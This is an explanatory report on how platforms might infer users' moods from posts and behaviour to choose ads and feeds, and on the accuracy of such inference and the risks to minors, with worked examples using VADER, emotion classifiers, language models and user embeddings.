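# Inferring mood to target advertising, and the harms to minors

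## What mood-based advertising is and how ads and feeds are chosen

Mood-based advertising uses an estimate of how people feel to decide which advertisements they see, or when they see them. The estimate can draw on what someone writes, watches, deletes or lingers on. Social media companies hold such records for billions of people, many of them under 18, and use the records to choose posts and videos as well as ads.

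Take a single case. A girl of 14 posts a selfie on a photo-sharing app, looks at it for a few minutes and deletes it. That evening, between two videos, she sees an ad for concealer. Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, alleged just such a practice before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025, in testimony that Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reproduced; Meta, Facebook's parent company, has called her memoir a mix of old claims and false accusations. Whatever happened at Facebook, the ad alone proves little. For it to be there because of the girl's mood, all of the following would have to hold:

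1. She deleted the photo because she felt bad. (She may have spotted a typo in the caption, or a friend may have asked her to take it down.)
2. The platform logged the deletion and kept the record where its advertising systems, or an advertiser, could use it.
3. Somebody, or some model, treated the deletion as a mood signal, meaning a piece of data that carries information about how a user feels. Nobody need have written the word "insecure" anywhere. A statistical link between deleting selfies and clicking on cosmetics ads would do.
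4. The signal changed the choice of ad, so that without it she would have seen something else.

That last condition is easy to forget. A cosmetics company that wants young customers in general might have paid to reach her anyway. If she had spent the week watching makeup tutorials, that alone would have given the platform reason to show her concealer. The ad would look the same on her screen in each case.

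### Affect, emotion, mood and sentiment

Affect is the general word for feeling states, brief or long. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these states all have valence, meaning they are pleasant or unpleasant. An emotion is usually defined as a short reaction to something in particular, such as embarrassment at a bad photo. A mood lasts for hours or days and need not be about anything in particular. The 1980 edition of the American psychiatric diagnostic manual compared emotions to weather and moods to climate.

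Psychologists do not all draw the line between mood and emotion there. The American Psychological Association currently offers two definitions of mood, one of which is a short-lived emotional state. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (Lane, 2026) describes how Beedie and colleagues reviewed more than 100 academic definitions and asked 106 people to explain the difference in their own words. Scholars and laypeople mostly distinguished the two by how long the feeling lasts and whether the person can identify a cause. Intensity turned out to be a poor guide. Lane's example is an athlete whose days of irritability from fatigue can be as intense as a sudden flare of anger at an official's decision.

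A deleted selfie is at best a sign of an emotion. A platform would need a series of such signs over days to infer a mood, which some psychologists describe as a running average of recent emotional episodes. Strictly speaking, an ad shown an hour after the deletion would be responding to an emotion. Public debate rarely distinguishes the two, and often the difference doesn't matter, but it does when someone claims to know that a teenager has been low all week.

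Sentiment is the least consistently defined of these words. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025), which covers software that uses feelings to personalise recommendations, defines it as a lasting evaluative attitude, such as how a person feels about a brand. Computer scientists who work with text use the word differently. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) separates a loose use, in which sentiment means any expressed opinion, from a narrow one, in which it means only whether the opinion is positive, neutral or negative. The familiar commercial form of sentiment analysis scores texts in this narrow sense, while an emotion classifier assigns named emotions such as sadness or anxiety.

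Researchers themselves confuse these categories. The recommender survey cites one study that classified awe, anger, amusement and fear as sentiment, although all four are short-lived emotions. Readers therefore learn little from a vendor's claim to detect "sentiment" or "mood" until the vendor explains what data the software uses and what it outputs.

### The tone of a text and the mood of its author

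The tone of a post's words can differ from what the author is expressing and from the author's mood while posting. Suppose a 16-year-old boy posts four lines from a mournful song. The words are sad, but he may be expressing delight that the band is touring again, and his mood that week may be boredom. The four lines alone give software good evidence of their tone, weaker evidence of what he meant, and very little evidence of his mood.

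Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes the emotion a speaker feels, the emotion the speaker is trying to convey, the emotion a listener perceives, and the emotionality of the language, regardless of whose emotions are involved. He notes that many systems measure only the last of these, even when their builders describe the goal as something else. He thinks that can be appropriate for customer reviews or personal diary posts, but not always. He says machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, but thinks they can infer some small aspect of it, in some contexts, well enough to be useful.

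For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 posts from 123 American adults, who marked the emotions each of their posts expressed. Other people and five large language models then labelled the same posts. Both matched the writers' own labels poorly, with agreement that the researchers rate as low to fair. Even a perfect match would not have captured mood, because the writers reported what they had put into a post, which is not quite the same as how they felt that day. Nobody in the study was younger than 18.

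The selfie case is harder still in one respect, because deleting a selfie produces no words to score. The same is true of pausing or scrolling back, so anyone looking for a feeling has to infer it directly from the act.

### How a free service earns money

Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are free for most users and sell advertisers the chance to appear in front of them. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion came from advertising. Some 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day that December, so advertising brought in about $55 per daily user over the year. Advertising made up a similar share between July and September 2026, at $63.06 billion of $64.60 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

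A business of this kind can grow by showing more ads, which is easier if people keep scrolling, or by charging more for each ad, which is easier if people respond to them. In 2025, Meta showed 12% more ads than the year before, and its average price per ad rose by 9%. Predicting what each person will do next helps with both.

Feed ranking, the automated ordering of the posts and videos a user sees, is based on that prediction. According to Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, its models use the features of a post, how other people have interacted with it and how people have engaged with similar content before to help select what people are most likely to engage with. On Facebook, one system orders posts from friends, groups and followed pages, another picks recommendations from strangers, and the feed combines both with advertisements.

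Platforms choose ads through an auction that weighs what each advertiser will pay together with the predicted action rate, the platform's estimate of the chance that this particular user will click, buy or otherwise respond. So nearly every item the girl with the deleted selfie sees in her feed, paid or unpaid, is placed there partly because of a forecast of how she will react. Both kinds of forecast can be made without knowing why she reacts. If she is more likely to watch a certain video to the end when she is unhappy, a model can exploit that pattern without anyone having labelled it unhappiness.

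### Ad targeting and ad delivery

Ad targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. Ad delivery is the platform's automated choice, each time a slot opens on someone's screen, of which ads to show from those the person is eligible to see. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) describes the two as separate phases, with delivery starting after the advertiser has submitted the ad and selected an audience.

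Suppose a cosmetics brand asks to reach people aged 13 to 17 in one state. 400,000 users match, but the brand's budget is only enough to reach 20,000, so Facebook chooses which of them see the ad. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains that this selection is far from random. It serves both the advertiser's stated goal, such as clicks or purchases, and Facebook's own goals, such as keeping users on the platform longer. Meta describes the role of the advertiser's goal in its *Bidding overview*, a guide for people who buy ads through its software. That goal determines which people get the ad, so an advertiser who wants app installs will reach people who are more likely to install the app.

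*Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022) uses the term "algorithmic-driven micro-targeting" for the platform's part in choosing who sees an ad, and stresses that Facebook does this for every ad, even when the advertiser specified only a broad, generic audience. This causes a problem for advertisers who want to compare two versions of an ad, because the platform may show the two versions to different kinds of people even when the advertiser gives both the same audience. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) sets out to reduce this problem.

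Most of the dispute over mood and advertising concerns the difference between the targeting options a company offers advertisers and the way its system delivers ads. A company could truthfully state that it gives advertisers no tool for targeting people by emotional state while its delivery system favours users who have just deleted a photo, because those users click more. A published list of targeting options therefore does not show how ads are delivered. A delivery system may also draw on thousands of behavioural signals, none of which tracks mood to any useful degree, so proof that ads go to the people most likely to click is not proof that they go to unhappy teenagers.

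### Personal, contextual and group-level uses

People use the phrase "mood targeting" for practices that need different data and raise different worries.

In the personal version, a platform or advertising firm infers one user's mood and uses that estimate to help choose which ad she gets. This is a form of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The selfie case belongs here if all four conditions hold.

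Contextual advertising places an ad according to the page, video or conversation it will appear beside, rather than who is viewing it. Some advertisers choose by emotional tone. For example, a travel company might pay to appear next to cheerful clips, and a charity next to moving ones. Nobody estimates what the viewer feels, although the advertiser may well hope that the clip has already affected her mood. On a personalised feed, however, the platform chose the clip partly from the viewer's own history, so an ad matched to the clip's tone is also indirectly matched to a profile of the viewer.

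In group-level reporting, the platform tells advertisers how a population feels, for instance that students in a certain country become anxious as exams approach. Advertisers receive no names or lists of users, but they can use the report to choose when to run a campaign. Someone still has to score individual posts or people to produce the average. Random errors partly cancel out across a million students, so the group figure can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are poor. Systematic errors, such as consistently misreading teenage slang, do not cancel out. Group reporting reveals less about each student, but all of them, including those who are calm, may see an ad timed for a period when students tend to feel low.

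Evidence for one of these practices is not evidence for the others. A sales presentation that describes teenagers as insecure on certain days would be evidence of group-level reporting, but showing that a particular girl saw a particular ad because she felt insecure would require ad delivery records.

### The age bands

A minor is anyone under 18, and in this report a teenager is someone aged 13 to 17. In American privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act defines a child as someone under 13. The minimum age for an account on Facebook, Instagram and most of their competitors is also 13. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets young people consent on their own to an online service's use of their data from age 16, and member states can lower that age to as little as 13.

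The 14-year-old with the deleted selfie is thus a minor in both the United States and Europe. She is too old for the American children's privacy statute, and whether her own consent counts in Europe depends on the country she lives in. This assumes that the platform has her age right, but many services have relied on the birth date a user types in. Methods for estimating or checking a user's age are called age assurance. Where they are weak, the advertising system treats a ten-year-old who enters a false year of birth as a teenager or an adult.

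## How software infers mood from posts and behaviour

The girl who deleted her selfie may have left records that evening both in words, such as a caption or a message to a friend, and in her behaviour, such as when she opened the app, how long she looked at the photo and what she did next. Most published methods for detecting feelings need words, so this section starts with those methods.

### Word lists

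The simplest approach is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program by the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues, looks up each word of a text in a dictionary that sorts words into categories, then reports the percentage of the text in each category. In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert compared their own tool with an edition of LIWC whose dictionary had roughly 4,500 words, about 900 of them in its positive and negative emotion categories.

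Suppose the girl had captioned her photo "ugh I look so bad today :(", which is six words and an emoticon. If "bad" is the only one of the six in the negative category, the text is 17% negative. If the dictionary also lists "ugh" as negative, it is 33% negative. Because a single entry can double the result for a short caption, these percentages are much more informative over several hundred words. The count also gives every word in a category the same weight, so "bad" counts as much as "unbearable".

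VADER, short for Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner, scores each word by how positive or negative it is. C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed it for social media text and published it in 2014. According to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, the list has about 7,500 entries, including emoticons, and ten people rated each one from −4 (most negative) to +4 (most positive). VADER uses the average rating as the word's score. A blog note titled *VADER* gives scores of 3.2 for "love" and −2.7 for "hate", though individual ratings of "hate" ranged from −1 to −4, and one rater gave "hateful" a +1.

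VADER then adjusts these values by rule. The rules stand in the open in Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the version that ships with NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for language processing:

- Words such as "so", "very" and "really" push a nearby sentiment word 0.293 further from zero. Words such as "slightly" pull it back by the same amount. The effect reaches three words ahead and shrinks a little with distance.
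- A negation such as "not" or "never" within the three words before a sentiment word usually multiplies its value by −0.74, so "not bad" comes out mildly positive.
- Capital letters add 0.733 to a word's strength if the rest of the text is in lower case, and each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to the total.
- If the text contains "but", whatever comes before it counts half and whatever comes after it counts one and a half times.

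Here is the caption under those rules, with the values in the released list.

| Item | Value in the list | Adjustment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ugh | −1.8 | none | −1.800 |
| I | the code drops one-letter words | | |
| look | not in the list | | 0 |
| so | a booster, with no value of its own | | 0 |
| bad | −2.5 | −0.293, from "so" | −2.793 |
| today | not in the list | | 0 |
| :( | −1.9 | −0.264, from "so", three places back | −2.164 |
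| Sum, s | | | −6.757 |

The last step squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to +1:

compound = s / √(s² + 15) = −6.757 / √(45.65 + 15) = −6.757 / 7.788 = −0.87

The constant 15 sets how quickly the score approaches its limits. A sum of −2 gives −0.46, but doubling the caption's sum to about −13.5 would move the score only from −0.87 to −0.96, so adding negative words to an already very negative text has little effect. The npm package *vader-sentiment*, a JavaScript version of VADER, treats any score at or below −0.05 as negative, and this caption is well below that. VADER also reports how much of the text is negative, neutral and positive, here 76.5%, 23.5% and 0%.

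The score looks right, but part of it is an accident. "So" was meant to strengthen "bad", and the code applied it to the frown as well because the frown happened to be within three places. A user whose complaint appears on Good First Issue ran into the same three-word window. VADER gave "nothing for redheads" a score of zero, and gave "nothing for redheads :(" a score of +0.34. The code has "nothing" on its list of negations, so it multiplied the frown's −1.9 by −0.74 and got +1.41. Adding a sad face made the sentence happier. (The documentation gives the frown as −2.2, but the user's score works out only with −1.9.)

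Slang causes a larger error, and one that matters more for teenagers. A 15-year-old might write "this fit is sick, I'm dead" under a friend's photo to say that the outfit is wonderful and the friend hilarious. VADER's list gives "sick" about −2, "dead" about −3, and "fit" a small positive value, presumably because the raters were thinking of exercise. The total is about −4 and the compound score about −0.7, so this delighted comment scores close to the unhappy caption. A company that averaged VADER scores over a friend group could mistake a week of compliments for a week of low mood.

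Texts can also be distressing without containing a single emotion word. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) is a set of 480 test items for studying how language models handle emotion, many of which convey a feeling through events alone, without words such as "sad" or "angry". VADER's median scores for these items pointed the wrong way in six of eight emotion categories. Grief scored +0.06 and rage +0.04, both slightly positive, while amazement scored −0.45. VADER did pick up the subject matter, since a story about a medical failure contains "died" and a story about financial betrayal contains "violations". These texts are deliberately harder than the average post, but a teenager who writes "mum's chair is still at the table" is also describing a loss without using an emotion word.

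*A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026), which used VADER on posts about health, identifies another difficulty that is common on any platform. When someone quotes a frightening claim, VADER scores the claim's words whether the person believes it, mocks it or just passes it on. The study therefore used the score only as a rough indicator of the text's tone, not of the writer's emotional state. Hutto and Gilbert's own evaluation of VADER was more favourable, finding a correlation of 0.88 between its scores and averaged human ratings of tweets. The two findings are compatible because the human raters were also judging the text.

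Classifying feelings only as positive or negative is crude. Grief and fury are both unpleasant, but people behave quite differently in each. Researchers therefore often add two dimensions to valence (how positive or negative a feeling is): arousal, the level of energy or agitation, and dominance, the sense of being in control. The 2025 version of Mohammad's *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* rates more than 55,000 English terms on all three. Using these ratings, a program can separate a low, tired post from an agitated one. However, it still looks up each word separately, and "dead" gets the same ratings whoever writes it.

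### Trained classifiers

An emotion classifier learns from examples which texts people associate with which feelings, so nobody has to write rules for words like "so" or "but". Training one requires a large collection of labelled posts, and the best-known in English is *GoEmotions*. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) created it by having people label about 58,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit with any of 27 emotions, or as neutral.

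According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), the comments date from 2005 to 2019 and have fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a median of 12. The builders filtered out some of the profanity and abuse. Three or five of the 82 raters labelled each comment, and 83% of the comments ended up with a single label. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%.

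That second figure is low, which limits what a classifier can learn. If two readers of a comment choose "annoyance" and a third chooses "disappointment", the training label will be "annoyance", and a model that answers "disappointment" will be marked wrong. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a project on emotion classification, lists the low agreement among the collection's weaknesses, along with very uneven numbers of examples per emotion. It also cites a finding that more labels fit a comment when the reader has no context for it, and classifiers usually receive comments without context.

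Training proceeds as follows. The builder starts with a general language model, such as Google's BERT, which has already learned from a great deal of ordinary text to fill in missing words. That first stage teaches it a lot about which words occur in which company. The builder then adds a final layer with 28 outputs, one for each label, and shows the model the GoEmotions comments. For each label the model computes a number z and converts it to a probability:

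p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training program then corrects the model by computing a penalty for each label, which is −ln(p) if the raters chose the label and −ln(1 − p) if they did not, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the raters marked a comment as sadness and the model gave sadness a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. The program adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the total penalty, and when the probability reaches 0.7, the penalty for sadness has fallen to 0.36. Builders call this second stage fine-tuning, and it is quick by the standards of the field. *Emo Pillars* made three passes through the data.

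The model outputs 28 probabilities, one for each label. For the girl's caption, it might give 0.5 for sadness, 0.4 for disappointment, 0.3 for embarrassment and almost nothing for the rest (these numbers are invented). Someone must then choose the threshold at which a label counts. With the same model and posts, an advertiser's contractor who sets the threshold at 0.2 will label far more teenagers as sad than one who sets it at 0.6.

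Developers also choose which emotions to label. *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark for emotion recognition, reprints the list used in GoEmotions, which includes embarrassment, nervousness, grief and remorse but not loneliness, boredom or insecurity. A company that wanted to find insecure 14-year-olds with a classifier trained on these labels would have to infer insecurity from other labels, perhaps embarrassment plus nervousness, and would have no comments labelled "insecure" to check whether that works.

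Demszky and colleagues' model scored an average F1 of 0.46 across the labels. F1 combines the share of the model's assigned labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. *Emo Pillars* reached 0.55 with a newer model in 2025. Both scores measure agreement with strangers who read the comments, so they don't show whether the models identified what the commenters felt.

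### Asking a large language model

With a large language model, the operator can skip the labelled data and ask about mood in plain English. The operator might give the model a user's last 50 posts, each with its date and time, and ask it to estimate how the writer felt on Thursday evening on a scale from −3 to +3, name the main emotion, point to the posts that support the answer, and reply "cannot tell" if the posts provide too little evidence.

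The model processes all of this as one long text. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of the reply, the software picks a piece, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. To measure uncertainty, an operator can look at those probabilities or run the same question ten times and see how much the answers vary. The output can be a number, a label or a paragraph, and can go straight into a database if the instruction specifies a format.

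The main advantage of language models is that they can use context. If the input includes a boy's earlier posts, and he uses "dead" whenever something makes him laugh, the model can interpret "I'm dead" accordingly. VADER cannot do this, and a classifier limited to 12 words at a time barely can. Language models can also interpret behaviour recorded as text, such as "21:04 posted photo. 21:09 deleted photo. 21:10 searched 'how to cover acne'". The distinction between methods for words and methods for behaviour is therefore less firm than it used to be.

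There are several reasons for caution about the results. A fluent reply that cites three posts looks like a considered judgement even when the posts support several other readings. Changing the wording of the instruction may change the answer. Large models can also misjudge what the writer felt, as human readers do. The five that Li and colleagues tested matched people's own labels for their posts poorly. A longer history of posts should help with slang and in-jokes, but it will not reveal the mood of a teenager who posts cheerful photos through a miserable month.

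The computing power needed has been an obstacle to using such models on everyone. Looking up seven words in a list takes almost no computing, whereas a large model has to process a user's entire history for each estimate, and a platform may have billions of users. One way around this is knowledge distillation, which *Emo Pillars* uses to train a much smaller model on a large model's outputs. A platform could run the large model once, on a sample of users, and then use the smaller one for routine estimates on the rest.

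### Behaviour without words

Many teenagers scroll far more than they post, so for most of the evening the software can use only their behaviour. It starts with a log of timestamped events and computes features from them, such as the number of minutes spent in the app after midnight. A model then relates these features to a mood.

The difficult part is finding out what people felt, so researchers usually ask them. Volunteers install an app that records how they use their phones and prompts them several times a day to rate their mood. The researchers then fit a model that predicts the ratings from the records. A platform could do the same with short questions inside its own app. It would need answers from only a small share of users, because the model can run on the logs of people who were never asked.

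Each type of record has a plausible link to mood and an equally plausible explanation that has nothing to do with it.

| Record | What might hint at low mood | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | opening the app at 3 a.m. on a school night | a flight, a holiday, a new baby in the house |
| Dwell time (seconds spent on an item) | watching a break-up video to the end, twice | she put the phone down |
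| Scrolling | fast, restless flicking and constant refreshing | waiting for a friend's reply |
| Searches | "why do I feel empty" | a psychology essay |
| Deletions | removing a selfie after a few minutes | a typo, or a friend who asked |
| Music | the same slow songs on repeat | learning to play them |
| Typing | slower typing, with more corrections | cold fingers |
| Photos | darker pictures with fewer people in them | winter |
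| Voice | quiet, flat speech with long pauses | a cold, or someone asleep next door |

These records differ a lot in how much they reveal about mood. A search is text, often frank, so the text methods apply to it directly. Dwell time is nearly useless for a single video. It is more useful over several weeks, because a model can learn what is usual for a user, which for some teenagers includes three hours of videos on a Sunday, and then look for departures.

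Published studies of posting times, phone use, typing rhythm, music, photographs and speech, many of them with adult volunteers, show that these records can carry some information about feelings. Error rates measure how much information they carry, and those rates depend heavily on who took part. For deleted selfies, the public has only Wynn-Williams's allegation, which, even if true, does not establish that deletions are linked to unhappiness.

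Companies have also sought patents on inferring feelings or traits from speech and text. Meta, for example, applied for a patent on inferring personality from what users write. A patent document alone shows only that someone at the company thought of the method. It doesn't show that anyone built a working product or put it into use, and large companies patent many things they never use.

Published work on inferring mood from voices and faces relies partly on recordings made for the purpose. *EmoS* describes two of the standard collections. One contains about 12 hours of two-person conversations, filmed from fixed camera angles with good sound. The other records people answering questions from a virtual interviewer in a clinical setting. *EmoS* says all the laboratory collections lack ecological validity, meaning that behaviour in the laboratory may not resemble behaviour in ordinary life.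 For example, a teenager mumbling over music in a bedroom with the television on would look and sound different from the people in either collection.

### From single posts to a person's state

All of these methods score one item at a time. To estimate how a person feels on Thursday evening, the software has to combine the scores, and how it combines them largely determines whether the result describes an emotion or a mood.

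A common technique is a weighted average of the posts' scores in which older posts count for less. A post of age a has the weight 2^(−a/h), where h is the half-life, the time it takes a post to lose half its weight. The estimate is the sum of the weighted scores divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose the girl's caption today scores −0.87, and her posts from the last three days scored −0.20, +0.40 and +0.50, going backwards. With a half-life of one day the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the estimate is:

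(−0.87 − 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.0625) / 1.875 = −0.43

With a half-life of six hours the estimate is −0.83, almost the same as the score for today's caption alone. With a half-life of a week it is −0.10, close to neutral. From the same four posts, the software could rate the girl as miserable, rather low or more or less all right, depending on the half-life an engineer picked. The longer the half-life, the closer the estimate is to what psychologists call mood rather than emotion.

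The software then compares the estimate with what is normal for her. Suppose her running average is usually around +0.30, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 0.25. An estimate of −0.43 is then 2.9 standard deviations below her usual level, which is a large drop. For a boy whose posts are full of grim jokes and whose average is usually −0.40, the same estimate is ordinary. Software without personal baselines would flag both, but a baseline takes weeks of history to build. Software that uses one can also miss a teenager who has been unhappy since he opened the account, because his baseline is already low.

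Software can also misjudge the mood of people who stop posting. Some people post more when they feel low, and others stop altogether. An average of posts leaves out the days without any, so a girl who goes quiet for a week keeps the score of her last cheerful photo unless the designer treats silence as a signal.

Software can combine different types of signals by multiplying odds. Suppose this girl is low on one evening in ten, so the odds that she is low start at 1 to 9. If she is twice as likely to delete a photo on a low evening as on any other, a deletion raises the odds to 2 to 9, or an 18% chance. If she is also 1.5 times as likely to play a certain playlist on low evenings, playing it raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Even with both signals, there is a 75% chance that she is not low. The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent. If she always plays that playlist while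 editing photos, the music adds less information than the calculation assumes, and 25% is too high.

### Mood information that nobody labelled

In the methods described so far, someone set out to detect a specific feeling. The systems that make predictions for feeds and ads can also pick up information about mood, even though nobody set them up to detect it.

Many of these systems represent each user as a list of numbers, called an embedding or a learned user representation. The list may have a few hundred entries, and nobody assigns them meanings. The system has a similar list for each video or ad. To predict a response, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so a high total means a good match. During training, the software compares its predictions with what users did and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. In systems that take recent behaviour into account,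 a user's list can change from hour to hour.

A toy version with two entries shows the effect. On an ordinary evening the girl's list is (0.8, 0.1). After she spends half an hour lingering on sad songs and deletes a photo, it is (0.3, 0.9). A video about feeling ugly has the list (0.2, 0.9). Its match with her list is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.25 on the ordinary evening and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87 after the half hour. The video has changed from an unlikely choice to a strong one, though no part of the system contains the word "sad". No engineer needs to know what the second number stands for.

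This happens only if mood changes behaviour in a way that is consistent across many users and useful for the prediction. Training then tends to preserve the trace of mood because it reduces the prediction error. The second number in the toy example might equally well represent the user being alone in the house, or the time being late.

A company can test whether its own representations of users contain information about mood. It would recruit volunteers, ask them how they feel at various moments, save the lists of numbers that represent them at those moments, and train a simple model, called a probe, to predict their answers from the lists. If the probe does better than chance on people it has not seen before, the lists carry information about mood. The company would then have to check that the probe was not relying on something easier to detect, such as the time of day. *AIPsy-Affect* addresses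 a similar problem in language models. Its test items leave out words like "sad", because a probe that seems to have found sadness inside a model may have found only the word.

Even a successful probe would not show whether the mood information affects what people see, because a list can contain a trace of mood that the prediction hardly uses. To find out, engineers would have to remove or alter that trace and see whether the choice of videos or ads changes. Outsiders cannot do this, since they have neither the lists nor the system that uses them. Deleting a field named "sadness" from the database would not be a reliable test either, because the trace could be in a few hundred unnamed numbers that the system needs for everything else it predicts.

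## How accurate mood inference is

A developer can check a mood classifier against the judgments of people who read a post or against what its writer reports feeling. The published scores for VADER and for the models trained on GoEmotions measure agreement with readers. They don't show whether a girl who wrote "ugh I look so bad today :(" felt bad, which someone would have to ask her to find out.

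Researchers less often check inferred moods against people's own reports, because they must find people who will share their posts and also say how they feel. Accuracy is usually lower in these tests.

### Facebook posts and the people who wrote them

Counting emotion words is the least accurate of these methods. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) describes four studies in which young adults reported how they felt throughout the day. Their reports and the emotion words in their Facebook posts did not predict each other. When the researchers simulated much larger samples, they found statistically significant relationships, but in three of the six models the relationship was the opposite of what theory predicts. A company with millions of posts could therefore become very confident of a link that is backwards.

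When human judges rated how emotional the posts were, their ratings consistently predicted how the participants felt.

*Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) reached a similar result to *Does Counting Emotion Words*. It compared word frequencies with a separate measure of emotion for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. Word frequencies therefore accounted for at most 4% of the variation in measured emotion (the square of the correlation). These findings also weaken some well-known claims about whole populations. For example, *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* (Warren, 2019) mentions a study that found more positive words in morning tweets, which was taken to mean that most people feel better in the morning.

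Predictions of depression look better, perhaps because depression lasts longer than a mood and software can draw on months of writing. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a correlation of 0.39 between depression levels and predictions from the Facebook posts of 1,000 people, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for well-being. Part of this accuracy may come from age and gender rather than from what people write. In *Head versus heart*, a language model's predictions from Facebook posts had a correlation of 0.31 with depression scores, but age and gender alone, both fields on a profile page, reached 0.25, and all three together reached only 0.32.

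*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study, used medical records instead of questionnaires to identify depression. The researchers asked patients at an urban emergency department to share their records and Facebook history. Of the 683 patients in the analysis, 114 had a diagnosis of depression. The researchers compared each of them with five patients who had no such diagnosis, using only posts from before the date of the diagnosis.

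Three measures are needed to understand the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the software flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises both across every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

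Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. If the operator lowers the threshold, the software finds more of the depressed patients but also wrongly flags more of the others.

The model of Eichstaedt and colleagues had an AUC of 0.69, just short of the 0.70 that researchers usually consider good. The AUC was 0.72 when the model used only posts from the six months before diagnosis and only patients who had written enough. It was 0.62 when the model predicted a diagnosis about three months ahead. Screening questionnaires did about as well as the model when other researchers checked them against medical records. Almost all of the predictive power came from the words people used, including frequent use of "I" and "me" and talk of tears, pain and loneliness. Posting times were nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.54, which weakens any claim that late-night activity reveals a user's state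 of mind.

Doctors often miss depression, so medical records are an imperfect standard too, and some of the comparison patients may have had it. *Predicting subjective well-being in a high-risk sample* reports AUCs of 0.7 to 0.89 across studies that detect mental health problems from online traces, but notes that the data used to check the predictions vary in quality. Some studies rely on people declaring an illness online, which is error-prone.

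### Language models compared with writers

Large language models are better at inferring mood than word lists, and often better than human readers. Li and colleagues tested five language models on posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions, and the models reached an average F1 of 0.40. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of those reached 0.28. The models outscored the more similar readers only because they found more of the emotions the writers had marked. When a model named an emotion, it was right 38% of the time, no more often than those readers.

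*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of the emotions writers report with those that readers and models infer. The researchers collected 7,200 social media posts from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland, who described the event behind each post, the emotion they had felt and the emotion they had expressed. Three readers labelled each of 1,440 posts. With six possible emotions, two readers matched each other with an average F1 of 0.57, but a reader matched the writer with only 0.47. The researchers' best model, trained on the remaining posts, reached 0.51. Developers who test software against readers' labels will therefore tend to overestimate how well it identifies what writers meant.

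Joy and sadness were the easiest to recognise. Disgust was among the hardest for both people and models, and pictures without their text helped little.

Bagdon and colleagues also looked at where information about writers' feelings gets lost. In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the writer expressed differed from the main one they had felt, and on those posts the readers' F1 fell by 0.25 and the model's by 0.21. Writers tended to leave out negative feelings and seldom added new ones. Understanding the event mattered even more. Readers whose account of the event was furthest from the writer's scored 0.34, while those whose account was closest scored 0.61. When the researchers trained the model on the writers' own descriptions of the events instead of the posts, its score rose to 0.60.

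Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts containing phrases such as "I feel afraid", removed the emotion word and asked 14 language models to fill it in. The models rarely found the exact word, though some picked one that was close in basic emotion. Choosing among 251 possible emotions is hard, however, and an advertiser might need to know only that a post is about some kind of fear.

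Results for speech are more mixed. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models on 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings right after talking. On a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means none, the models scored around 0.3 for valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and close to 0 for arousal (how energized the speaker feels). Human listeners did no better on arousal, so the recordings may not convey it. A system with these limits might detect that a teenager feels bad but be unable to tell whether he is anxious or exhausted.

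The models did much better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them, with valence scores rising to between 0.6 and 0.8 on the most personally significant material. The language model that reached 0.8 had also judged which material was significant, so the grading was not independent. The pattern is still plausible, because a girl describing her own break-up gives software more evidence of her mood than a girl sharing a joke about break-ups.

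Text can also become more positive without a clear change in reported mood. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a small randomised pilot trial of AI-guided mindfulness training, the writing of people using the specialised program became more positive than that of people using a general chatbot, but the two groups' emoji ratings of their own mood did not differ significantly. A pilot trial can miss a real difference, but a company that measured only the text would have inferred an improvement in mood that participants did not report.

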